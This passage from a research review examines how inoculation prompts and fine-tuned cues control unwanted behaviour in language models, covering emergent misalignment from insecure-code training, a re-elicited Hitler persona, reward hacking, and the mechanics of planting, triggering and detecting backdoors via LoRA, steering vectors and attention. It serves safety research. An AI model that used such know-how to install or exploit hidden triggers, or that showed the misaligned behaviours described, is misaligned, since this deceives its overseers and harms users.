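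The light that started at 0.8 in the blocking example also ended at 0.9, with the tone at 0.1. No test on the trained rats could tell these two cases apart, because they differ only in the light's effect before training. Similarly, if a language model shows the behavior when the prompt returns, that doesn't prove fine-tuning created the cue. Researchers also need to test the prompt on the model before fine-tuning.

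*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) makes this correction when measuring backdoor strength. It takes the increase in the unwanted trait when a cue replaces a neutral prompt, then subtracts the corresponding increase in the untrained model. The same calculation gives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the blocking light and 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the overshadowing light.

Wichers and colleagues propose an equation that has room for both explanations:

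change without the prompt = k × (T* − T_P)

T* is the level of the trait in the training answers, and T_P is the level the prompt brings out before training. The factor k is the share of what the model learns with the prompt present that carries over to requests without it. Blocking makes the bracketed term small, and conditionalization makes k small.

They estimated k by training GPT-4.1 mini on answers that combined two styles, such as playful and brief. Across 32 comparisons, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. Nearly everything the model learned carried over, so the inoculation must have worked by leaving little to learn. The equation also explains an unwanted effect of inoculating against playfulness in answers that were both playful and empathetic. The model didn't learn empathy either, because playful answers already tend to be empathetic.

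In four other settings, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behavior before training also inoculated better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Blocking predicts this but doesn't explain the Qwen-2-7B cheating experiment. None of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, so there was nothing to block further learning, yet the prompts still worked. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had no instruction training and followed instructions poorly. After training, inoculated and ordinary models cheated at similar rates when told to, which suggests that the inoculated model had learned to cheat and to connect cheating with the instruction. The instruction's meaning still mattered, since unrelated instructions worked much worse, perhaps because a sentence about passing one test was easier to link to cheating once training began.

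### Does any fixed prompt work?

Two findings by Tan and colleagues favor blocking. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure-code data that make it broadly misaligned, and varied the training prompt. If conditionalization fully explained inoculation, an irrelevant prompt should work about as well as a relevant one. Instead, harmful answers to general questions became much rarer when the prompt described the model as malicious and evil, or said that its code often contained subtle errors. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not help, and neither did an arbitrary string. The inoculated models also still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the prompt had not become a cue for everything in the training data.

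Their experiment with two invented characters comes closest to a blocking experiment in animals. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it only on German answers. When this second stage used the Alice prompt, the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When it used "You are a helpful assistant", the model switched to German as Bob too. If the researchers skipped the first stage and trained the model on German answers with the Alice prompt, it also spoke German beyond that prompt.

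The same prompt therefore worked only when the model already associated it with German, as blocking predicts. But skipping the first stage also meant that the model never learned that Bob speaks Spanish or that the names matter. A better control would first teach the model that Alice speaks French and Bob speaks Spanish, then train it on German with the Alice prompt. If the model then switched from Spanish to German when prompted with Bob, that would be strong evidence for blocking. In another version of the experiment, Alice stood for capitals, and the Alice prompt inoculated only weakly against them.

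Riché and Warncke replicated and extended seven setups from the two original papers, mostly with smaller models, and added irrelevant training prompts such as a fact about Venus. In the setups with bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), at least some irrelevant prompts reduced emergent misalignment. For insecure code, training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" was enough to reduce it. Neither prompt includes a harmful request, so blocking can't explain the reduction.

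However, irrelevant prompts had no such effect in the Spanish-and-capitals setup, and they even helped the two traits spread to new requests. In the setup based on online arguments, irrelevant prompts reduced toxic answers, but on average by less than inoculation prompts did.

Riché and Warncke's most useful test was to reword the inoculation prompt thousands of times. Each version still requests the unwanted behavior, so blocking should still work, but the model no longer has a fixed phrase to use as a cue. With a single prompt requesting only capitals, models trained to answer in French and in capitals showed almost none of either trait at test time. With many versions, the models answered in French again but still did not use capitals. Conditionalization had apparently hidden the French, while blocking probably kept the models from learning to use capitals.

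The unwanted trait also came back in most other setups. Rewording the prompts removed the benefit of inoculation for insecure code and most of it for reward hacking, which is evidence for conditionalization. But the reworded prompts may also have been worse at bringing out the behavior before training, which would also weaken blocking. Each data point came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published results, though how much varies by setup, and that when inoculation works well, it mainly works as intended.

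### Harmful answers behind harmless prompts

Training prompts can leave a cue even when their wording varies. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, and phrased the request in many ways. The models gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. The average rate rose to 7.1% when the same questions were put in a classroom setting, even though the added text said that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. Control models trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the classroom text.

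In the controls, the classroom text didn't bring out harmful answers by itself, so it must have brought out something the models learned in training. That favors conditionalization, at least for the part of the misalignment that returned. The effect was far weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

In the next experiment, the training prompt was "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and the examples again contained insecure code. If the trained model gives harmful answers when it sees this prompt again, it may simply be following the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also tried harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a truthful assistant". With these prompts, the eight inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave harmful answers, but the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. The effect was especially strong with a prompt that encouraged politically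 incorrect answers.

Blocking alone would not produce this, because an untrained model has no tendency to answer harmfully when told to be truthful. The cue is also broader than the training prompt, but not every description of the assistant works as a cue. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt calling the model helpful, honest and harmless did not bring out misalignment. The models may have learned to misbehave when a prompt gives them an unusual personality, but nobody has tested this directly.

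### The Hitler persona

Dubiński and colleagues also tried to inoculate GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona described earlier, which a formatting instruction brings out. They trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with the formatting instruction but without the prompt, four models never called themselves Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Inoculation failed in one of the remaining three, which the researchers excluded from later tests.

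When the prompt was restored, the rate was near 100%. The same prompt had the opposite effect on models trained without inoculation, lowering the rate from 31% to zero. The prompt's ordinary meaning therefore can't explain the near-100% rate. Training must have tied the persona to the prompt, which is good evidence for conditionalization. Harmful answers to general questions followed the same pattern more weakly. Inoculated models gave them 6% of the time without the prompt and 13% with it, while uninoculated models gave them 11% of the time without it.

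Similar prompts also elicited the behavior, but unevenly. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate at which models called themselves Hitler ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others. Part of this effect doesn't come from inoculation, because the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation.

When the researchers left out the formatting instruction, they found no unusual behavior under any of the prompts, so the inoculation prompt does not trigger the behavior on its own. It behaves more like a modulator of the link between the format and the persona, or like part of a compound cue.

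If the prompt accompanied all the training examples, as the description suggests, adding the separate effects of prompt and format would not easily produce this pattern. Ordinary examples far outnumbered the Hitler ones, so an additive learner would associate the persona with the format. The format alone should then bring out the persona, but in most of the inoculated models it almost never did. The interaction between prompt and format may have come from the model's existing knowledge, since an instruction about roleplaying already matters more for personal questions than for mathematics. Testing the prompt with other trained formats would help show whether it modulates the response to a format or forms a compound cue with it.

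A second inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, gave a cleaner result. The rate at which models called themselves Hitler was 90% with the prompt and zero without it. Harmful answers to general questions fell to 2% without a prompt but reached 13% with some test prompts, including some that did not lead the models to call themselves Hitler.

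### Training on a model's own answers

Anthropic has begun to use inoculation in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's reinforcement learning experiments, when the model was tested without the training prompt. Such training is *on-policy*, because the model learns from its own answers, while *off-policy* fine-tuning uses answers from another model or a person. Blocking should be stronger on-policy, because an answer the model wrote under the inoculation prompt is already likely under that prompt.

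The researchers tested this with 6,000 trivia questions paired with confidently wrong answers. The inoculation prompt told the model to get trivia wrong and be truthful about everything else. Either the model or another model wrote the answers under this prompt. Since a model learns almost nothing from an unfiltered sample of its own answers, the researchers discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". They later repeated the comparison with other filters, prompts and subjects. The table gives the rates of harmful answers to general questions that came with the training prompt or a similar educational framing.

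| Model and training answers | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, stricter filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
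| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy training usually helped, sometimes a great deal, which is evidence for blocking. But GPT-4.1 still gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong trivia answers. The untrained model gave almost none with the same prompt, so even on-policy training had created a cue. Qwen3-32B often did not benefit from on-policy training.

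The insecure-code experiment provides the best evidence for blocking because it also included training without the educational request. GPT-4.1 models trained that way on GPT-4.1's own insecure code gave harmful answers to 28.7% of ordinary questions. When training included the request, the rate was 0%, even when the test prompts included the educational framing. Training on the model's own answers was therefore not enough to prevent the harmful behavior, and the training request also had to make those answers unsurprising.

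To vary the surprise more gradually, Dubiński and colleagues had five models write wrong answers and sorted them into sets by how improbable they were under the model to be trained. In inoculated DeepSeek-V3.1 models, harmful answers under the training prompt rose from 0.2% with the least surprising set to 8.7% with the fourth, then fell to 7.4% with the fifth. Models trained on the same sets without inoculation gave harmful answers 17.9% to 24.9% of the time, with no upward trend. This is what one would expect if the prompt accounted for the lying but not for the details that made some answers improbable. However, the more surprising sets also contained more answers from smaller or less similar models, so they may have differed in other ways.

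Reasoning traces, in which a model works through a request before answering, had a less certain effect. In them, the model may state that the user wants a wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from Qwen3-32B, with and without the traces. Under the training prompt, the model trained without traces gave harmful answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the model trained with them. Both rates are far below the 18.4% that followed training on an earlier set of answers written without reasoning, but those answers seem to have been much shorter, so the difference may not be due to reasoning alone.

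The drop from 6.3% to 3.1% is consistent with blocking, because the trace gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer. But when Qwen3-32B learned from DeepSeek's traces, the rate was 17.0%, slightly above the 15% to 16% in the earlier experiments without traces.

### Prompts with the opposite meaning

After inoculation against the Hitler persona, some models also called themselves Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" led models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt to give harmful answers. A model that followed either test prompt would behave well, so the models must be responding to something else that the test prompts share with the training data, such as a word or a topic.

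Pearce's similarity formula shows how shared words could have this effect. If each word counts as one element, ignoring word endings, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" has six elements and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" has five. They share three, so their similarity is 9/(6 × 5) = 0.3. A behavior linked to the first prompt would partly carry over to the second, even though "never" reverses the instruction.

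But shared words can't explain the results with the 20th-century prompt. Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" left 15 of its 16 words but eliminated the persona, while some paraphrases with quite different words elicited it. These models seem to have responded to the prompt's meaning, so what counts as the cue can differ between two prompts that inoculate against the same behavior. Similarity in the model's internal activations might predict which prompts act as cues better than the number of shared words does.

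*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports an intermediate case. The researchers used a made-up token as the cue, and models often still misbehaved when a prompt negated the token. They conclude that the models respond more to the token than to its meaning in context. But English synonyms for the token often worked as cues too, which a response to the token alone can't explain. Both effects varied widely in strength between training runs.

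When a prompt of opposite meaning blocks learning, that is not always evidence for conditionalization. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. Fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4.1 on these lists raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favorite animal from 10% to 25%. Training with a prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The researchers suspect that the lists make the word "owl" more prominent in the model without conveying any affection for owls. A prompt about hating owls could block the learning by making the word prominent in advance.

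A developer who writes a prompt forbidding a behavior may bring it out instead. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to prevent this by training on clean examples with negated and unrelated prompts. Such examples could teach the model that "never" matters, but training on them would not by itself show whether the remaining cue triggers the behavior or modulates it.

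## What activations and weight changes show about the cue

Researchers who have a model's weights can study how a cue changes the model's internals as well as its answers. At each position in the text, a model has a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which every layer updates. Fine-tuning changes these updates. A change much cruder than adding a new part that detects the cue can be enough to create a backdoor.

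### Low-rank updates and steering vectors

A layer does much of its work by multiplying activations h by a matrix of weights W. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that leaves W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B. The layer then computes

Wh + BAh

In the simplest case, rank 1, A is a single list of numbers c and B is a single list v, so the update is (c · h)v. The number c · h measures how well the activations h match the pattern c, and v is the direction in which the update pushes them. If c matched only the cue, the update would push the activations only when the cue was present. Higher ranks add more pairs of c and v. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA in these terms, with A setting the conditions and B steering.

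A *steering vector* adds the same v to the activations whatever the input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats this as a change to the constant term that a layer adds to its output. A backdoor would presumably need a change that depends on the input.

### A backdoor from one constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied fine-tuned models that apply what their training examples only implied. For example, a model trained to choose risky options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA and examined the vectors that the update added at 40 positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These vectors nearly always lay along a single line.

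This result does not fully show that the update is constant, because the comparison ignored the vectors' lengths and whether they pointed forward or backward along the line. An update that was large only when a cue was present would have given the same result. The comparison also left out the backdoor task. Steering vectors that the researchers trained from scratch provide better evidence, since they cannot vary with the input.

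In the backdoor task, the model had to choose the risky option when a cue was present and the safe option otherwise. The researchers trained one vector and added it at the last position before the answer, with or without the cue. Accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the same kind.

The model scored below the original model on a further test of whether it could report having a backdoor. Ordinary LoRA also failed this test, so the failure doesn't show that the task needs a conditional update. The success is limited evidence too, because it covers one model and one kind of choice, and the researchers did not report trying the cue with unrelated requests.

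### How a constant push can depend on a cue

The likely explanation involves *attention*, the operation by which one position in the text collects information from earlier ones. The collecting position produces a query q, and each position j it can draw on has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The collecting position receives a weighted sum of the values, with more weight on vⱼ the better q matches kⱼ. The weights are proportional to exp(q · kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in q, and they add up to 1.

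Ignoring positional encoding, adding a constant δ to the query changes each attention score by δ · kⱼ/√d. The keys depend on the text, so the same δ has different effects on different prompts. Suppose ten positions have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.1. One holds the cue, and only its value pushes toward the risky option, by one unit at full weight. In the original model, the attention output contains 0.1 units of that push. If δ raises only the cue's score, by 4, the cue's weight becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), and the output contains 0.86 units. Without the cue, the output contains no push toward the risky option, even with δ added.

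Wang and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind and offer preliminary evidence. When they kept the steering vector but replaced the queries at the last position with those of the original model in every layer, the cue stopped working. Attention from the last position therefore seems necessary, but they did not test whether the cue's values push the model toward risk.

If they do, the cue is a direct trigger. It pushes the model toward risk by itself, and the question adds nothing to that push. Training lets the cue take effect, whereas an occasion setter lets the target take effect. However, a constant vector could also produce the other two structures, so a constant change to the model does not imply that the cue has a constant effect. If earlier layers had already combined the cue and the request into one feature, the new query could pick up that compound. It could also pick up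 a signal that strengthens whatever the request already evokes, which would make the cue a modulator.

### What a constant vector can and cannot teach

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested constant vectors much more widely in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained one vector per layer in each of 18 models and added it at every position. On 17 classification and question-answering tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. The constant vectors also achieved 78% on a conditional task, in which the model had to repeat its input only if a condition held.

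They also found a limit to what constant vectors could learn. In one experiment, four models had to sort lists of made-up words into three classes by various rules. Before training, the researchers checked whether a linear classifier could read the right answer from the original model's activations. It could when the rule depended on the first letter or the number of words, and constant vectors learned those rules with 70% to 100% accuracy. When the rule depended on the number of vowels, both the classifier and the vectors stayed near chance (33%). LoRA did somewhat better, reaching 52% and 55% in the two models for which the researchers report rank-64 results.

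Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input can make a behavior depend on a cue only if the original model already distinguishes inputs with the cue from inputs without it. The original model probably does this for Python formatting or a seafood theme. A backdoor that requires three random words together may be harder to install this way, because the model must already represent the combination as well as each word.

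Fine-tuning may not have learned a constant vector even when one is enough. Gröger and colleagues split each LoRA update into its average over inputs and the part that varies. The average alone kept 85% of the gain on the 17 tasks, but the varying part alone kept 61%, so either could often provide much of the gain. When the model had to learn an arbitrary table of words, the average kept only 64%. A backdoor with an arbitrary cue is perhaps closer to that table than to ordinary question answering.

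Constant vectors also offer a possible reason why harmful training spreads. A single push toward bad advice affects every request. Confining it to medicine requires either an existing difference between medical and other requests that changes the push's effect, or an update that varies with the input. Soligo and colleagues make this contrast in the title of their 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Tan and colleagues raise the possibility that models generalize broadly by default because the broad solution is more stable. If they are right, mixing in harmless chat would penalize the broad push, and a model that already distinguishes code from chat could make the push depend on that difference. Nobody has checked whether conditional misalignment arises this way.

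### Prompts that recreate the training state

Inoculated models sometimes misbehave under prompts that share few words with the inoculation prompt, such as "You write secure code". In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent such prompts similarly to the inoculation prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, always with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller models gave harmful answers 48.1% of the time under that prompt and 1.2% of the time with no system prompt.

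The researchers tried 18 system prompts. For each one, they recorded the activations at the last position before the answer and compared them with the average for the inoculated training examples. They used one set of questions for this comparison and another to measure harmful answers. They also ran a version in which the inoculated behavior was writing in capitals.

The table gives rank correlations between each kind of similarity and how often the behavior returned. A correlation of 1 means the prompts rank in the same order on both measures, and −1 means the opposite order.

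| Behavior and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative values are probably partly due to the choice of prompts. Several were requests to write in the style of a herald or town crier, which suggests capitals without mentioning them, while "Do not write in uppercase" is close to the inoculation prompt in wording and topic. The researchers also picked the layer with the highest correlation, but they apparently used separate prompts to pick it, which should limit how much this choice inflates the results.

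Kwon and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that similar activations cause the behavior to return. Another possible explanation is that some prompts, such as "You give bad advice", would produce harmful answers in any model that follows instructions. The correlations use the inoculated models' rates without subtracting the original model's, so part of the pattern may come from the prompts' ordinary meaning.

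A causal link could also be consistent with all three accounts. Pearce's similarity rule for compound cues could apply to activations as well as words, but a direct trigger or a modulator would also generalize to cues that the model represents similarly. Checking whether a prompt affects some questions much more than others could distinguish the accounts, but averaging over questions hides those differences.

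### Detecting the cue and producing the behavior

If A determines when a LoRA update acts and B steers the model, a backdoor's cue should change the output of A. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in 75 backdoored LoRA updates to five models. In every case, prompts with the cue produced larger spikes in A's output than clean prompts did, and the spikes were concentrated at a few positions in the text. Monitoring about 5% of the places where LoRA had changed the model caught 98.49% of prompts with a cue. The method rejects prompts and leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the spikes cause the behavior. A would also spike if it detected a combination of cue and request rather than the cue alone.

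Fine-tuning can leave a trace of the cue in the weights that is irrelevant to how the backdoor works. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the cue from weight changes alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But after Khilar reset all the weights the method uses to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts.

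*Activation patching* tests more directly which components cause the effect. A researcher saves a model's activations on a prompt with the cue, then runs the model with the cue corrupted, restores one component's saved activations, and measures how much of the effect returns. Suppose a model's preference for French over English is 8 with the cue and −2 with the corrupted cue. If restoring one component raises it to 4.2, that component recovers (4.2 + 2)/(8 + 2), or 62%, of the effect.

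*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Gaperon-8B, a model in which three Latin words switch the output from English to French. The model's developers planted this cue during pretraining, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuned backdoors.

The researchers found that the cue takes effect in three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads (units that each collect information from other positions) combine the parts of the cue at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The combined signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that classifiers trained to recognize French do not detect. Finally, the last layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

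The cue itself is a kind of compound. Scrambling the pieces of its words stopped it from working, but it worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders. These results don't show whether the cue forms a compound with the text before it. In its original order, the cue worked on 98.9% of English passages. That looks like a direct trigger, but a broad modulator might do the same in Gaperon, because its training included so much French that almost any passage may have some tendency to continue in French.

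Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the attention heads that respond to the cue with those that encode the language of ordinary text. They studied three sizes of the Gaperon model, with cues for French and German. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both groups, far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, with or without the cue. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models.

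Both studies found that the model detects the cue early and that the cue's effect on the output relies on mechanisms the model uses for ordinary language. Their findings differ on the layers in between. In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues found important shared heads in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found little contribution from individual components between layer 8 and the last layer, apart from a noisy one at layer 17. This may be partly because one study replaced the real cue with fake Latin phrases and the other replaced it with noise.

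Attention heads also affect the backdoor in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose cue is "Current year 2024". In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), forcing a single head in a key layer to attend equally to all positions reduced the backdoor's success by 38% to 60%. This result doesn't show whether such a head detects the cue, carries its signal or helps produce the response.

Separating detection from production is useful for disabling a backdoor without damaging the behavior it uses. It doesn't show whether the cue modulates or triggers that behavior, because both require detecting the cue and affecting the output. That depends on whether the cue's signal can produce the behavior without a signal from the request.

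### Internal signs of each kind of control

Suppose researchers had found a direction in a model's activations that causes harmful answers, and could measure activity along it just before the model answers. They would need both a neutral request, such as converting a recipe to metric units, and a question that training had linked to harm. The values below are invented, but the pattern follows from the three accounts.

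| Prompt | Direct trigger | Modulator | Compound cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral request with cue | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Linked question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linked question with cue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Linked question with cue, after blocking the question's own path to harm | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The trigger adds 3 to both the linked question and the neutral request. The modulator adds 3 to the linked question only. The compound adds 3 to the linked question and 1 to the neutral request, which partly resembles the trained pair.

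The test in the last row distinguishes a modulator from a compound. Researchers would first find the components through which the question alone produces harmful activity, then disable them. A modulator works by strengthening that path, so the cue should lose its effect. A compound has its own path, which should still work. However, the two paths may share components, so disabling one could damage the other.

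A cue may also look like a trigger in one layer and a modulator in another. This would happen if it added the same amount to the activations for every request in an early layer, and later layers turned that into amounts that differ between requests. Researchers should therefore measure several layers as well as the final answer.

Gröger and colleagues measured something similar, using worked examples in the prompt instead of a trained cue. They calculated the average change that four examples made to the activations, then added this average to prompts without examples. This reproduced 64% of the examples' effect on style and language, and 46% of their effect on tasks such as copying the input. For LoRA updates trained in the same runs, the average changes reproduced 87% and 89% of the effects. The effect of text in a prompt may therefore depend more on the request than the effect of fine-tuning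 does, which is compatible with modulation. However, the model had not been trained to respond to the examples as a cue.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) makes a similar comparison for inoculation prompts, testing whether the change they make to the activations can replace them during training. Steering the model with this change at every layer did not reproduce the prompts' effect on the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights), and stronger steering made the match worse. This could mean that the prompts act differently on different requests. However, a change in an early layer already carries forward to later ones, so adding the full change at every layer may simply overshoot.

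None of these studies measured activations while pairing a fine-tuned cue with both linked and neutral requests. The Hitler persona would be a good test case because the inoculation prompt elicited it only when a formatting instruction was also present. Researchers could record how the prompt changes activations at one layer when the formatting instruction is present, then add that change to a run with neither. If the persona appeared, the model would already have combined the two cues by that layer. If it appeared only after they restored the formatting instruction, the prompt's effect would still depend on the instruction at that layer, as expected of a modulator.

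## How to test whether a fine-tuned cue modulates or triggers

The basic test uses only a model's answers. A researcher fine-tunes a model so that a cue brings out a behavior with one kind of request, then tries the cue with other kinds. No published study appears to include the full experiment, but several include parts of it.

### The training data

Suppose behavior A is answering in French and the target requests are questions about gardening. The cue is a meaningless phrase in the system prompt. A second phrase plays the same role for questions about car repair. Questions about household budgets never come with a cue, and a third of their answers end with a fixed sentence, which is behavior B.

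| Request | Cue | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | First phrase | French |
| Gardening | None | Ordinary English |
| Car repair | Second phrase | French |
| Car repair | None | Ordinary English |
| Household budget | None | English, a third of the time with the fixed sentence |

The budget questions correspond to X, the separately trained stimulus in the animal experiments. If every answer to them already ended with the fixed sentence, the cue could not make that sentence more common.

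The two behaviors must be able to occur in the same answer but should otherwise be unrelated. French and capital letters would be a poor pair. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, researchers took models that responded to eight cues and trained them to ignore one cue at a time. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore a cue for uppercase or lowercase letters also disabled the cue for French, but training it to ignore one of the cues for a fixed sentence left the French cue almost intact. Earlier training may also link two behaviors, as Hahm and colleagues found with their invented characters. Fine-tuning a separate model on French alone would show whether it also starts producing the fixed sentence.

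After training, the researcher presents the first phrase with an empty request, an unrelated request such as a unit conversion, and a request of each of the three kinds used in training. Finally, the researcher fine-tunes the model again on unrelated requests that include the first phrase and have English answers, then retests the phrase with gardening questions.

### What each account predicts

The table shows how the first phrase should change the model's answers, compared with an unfamiliar phrase of the same form.

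| Request and behavior | Direct trigger | Modulator | Compound cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty: French | Large rise | No change | Moderate rise |
| Unrelated: French | Large rise | No change | Small rise |
| Gardening: French | Large rise | Large rise | Large rise |
| Budget: French | Large rise | No change | Small rise |
| Budget: fixed sentence | No change | No change, or a rise if the cue strengthens whatever the request evokes | No change |
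| Car repair: French | Large rise | Often some rise | Small rise |
| Gardening after retraining: French | Little or no rise | Large rise | Somewhat smaller rise |

Scoring answers to the budget questions for both French and the fixed sentence helps show what the cue acts on. A cue that directly triggers French makes the model answer these questions in French. A cue that amplifies the model's usual response to a request should make the fixed sentence more common. If neither behavior changes, the cue may act only on the link between gardening and French, or it may belong to a compound that hardly carries over to budget questions.

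The prediction for car repair is based on findings in animals and people, where a modulator often affects the targets of other modulators. It is less certain than the other predictions because psychologists still disagree about how much of this transfer to expect.

In Pearce's theory, a trained cue produces a stronger response by itself than with a new stimulus, so a compound cue should bring out more French with an empty request than with a unit conversion. A direct trigger should work about equally well with both.

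A compound can also keep more of its effect after retraining than the two thirds it kept in the earlier worked example. Suppose the researcher retrains the cue with one kind of unrelated request until the response is gone. The new pair must acquire a strength of −0.33 to cancel what carries over from the trained pair. A quarter of this carries back to the trained pair, which keeps 1 − 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.92 of its original response. With ten kinds of unrelated request, the trained pair keeps 0.74, and with very many it keeps close to two thirds. Retraining on a narrow set of requests could therefore make a compound look like a modulator.

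### Checking that the behavior depends on the cue

Before interpreting any of these tests, the researcher needs to know that training has worked. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose measures for *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to show a behavior they want to study. The main measure is the rate of the behavior on prompts with the cue,

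r = E[1{M(x) ∈ Y(x)}]

Here M(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, and Y(x) is the set of answers that count as the behavior. The expression in brackets is 1 when the answer is in that set and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rate, r. The same rate on prompts without the cue is r_c. Training has worked if r is high and r_c is low.

The researchers trained their own models to show biases in answering medical questions, such as choosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. For each bias, they wrote cases that differed only in whether they contained the relevant feature. They trained on 1,500 cases with the feature and 500 without it, and found that the cases without it helped the model learn to show the bias only when the feature was present.

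In the French experiment, the same gardening questions should appear with and without the cue, because a different question could itself change the rate. Repeating this for every kind of request and comparing the pairs of rates shows whether the cue's effect depends on the request.

Some cues fail this first check. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports training a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each of several candidate cues, with a call to an "oracle" as the planted behavior. Phrases in the style of a system prompt worked best. With them, the model called the oracle 94% to 95% of the time when the cue was present and 0% to 18% of the time when it was absent. With medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", the model called the oracle 28% to 29% of the time even without the cue. A model that had learned the behavior without any cue showed it 32% of the time,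 so the medical phrases had done little to confine it.

A model can also have acceptable rates on both measures and still be unsuitable. Wang and colleagues compared two models that had learned the same quirk about baking cakes, and both showed it about 71% of the time. In ordinary conversation, one answered normally and the other repeated itself. The second might respond strangely to an empty request or a unit conversion for reasons unrelated to the cue. The researchers therefore also test general knowledge and conversation quality. In their medical models, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers preserved these abilities better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

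### When addition looks like a gate

Suppose the log-odds of a French answer are −6 with neither the cue nor a gardening question. The cue and the gardening question each add 4, whether or not the other is present. In the second pair of columns, the cue adds nothing by itself and 4 when the question is about gardening.

| Prompt | Addition: log-odds | Addition: rate | Interaction: log-odds | Interaction: rate |
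|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.25% | −6 | 0.25% |
| Cue only | −2 | 12% | −6 | 0.25% |
| Gardening only | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |
| Both | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |

In the first case, adding the separate increases in the rates would predict about 24% for the pair. The actual rate is 88%, so the cue appears to gate the behavior, but the log-odds show no interaction. The interaction is the log-odds for both, minus the log-odds for each one alone, plus the log-odds for neither. That gives 2 − (−2) − (−2) + (−6) = 0 in the first case and 2 − (−6) − (−2) + (−6) = 4 in the second.

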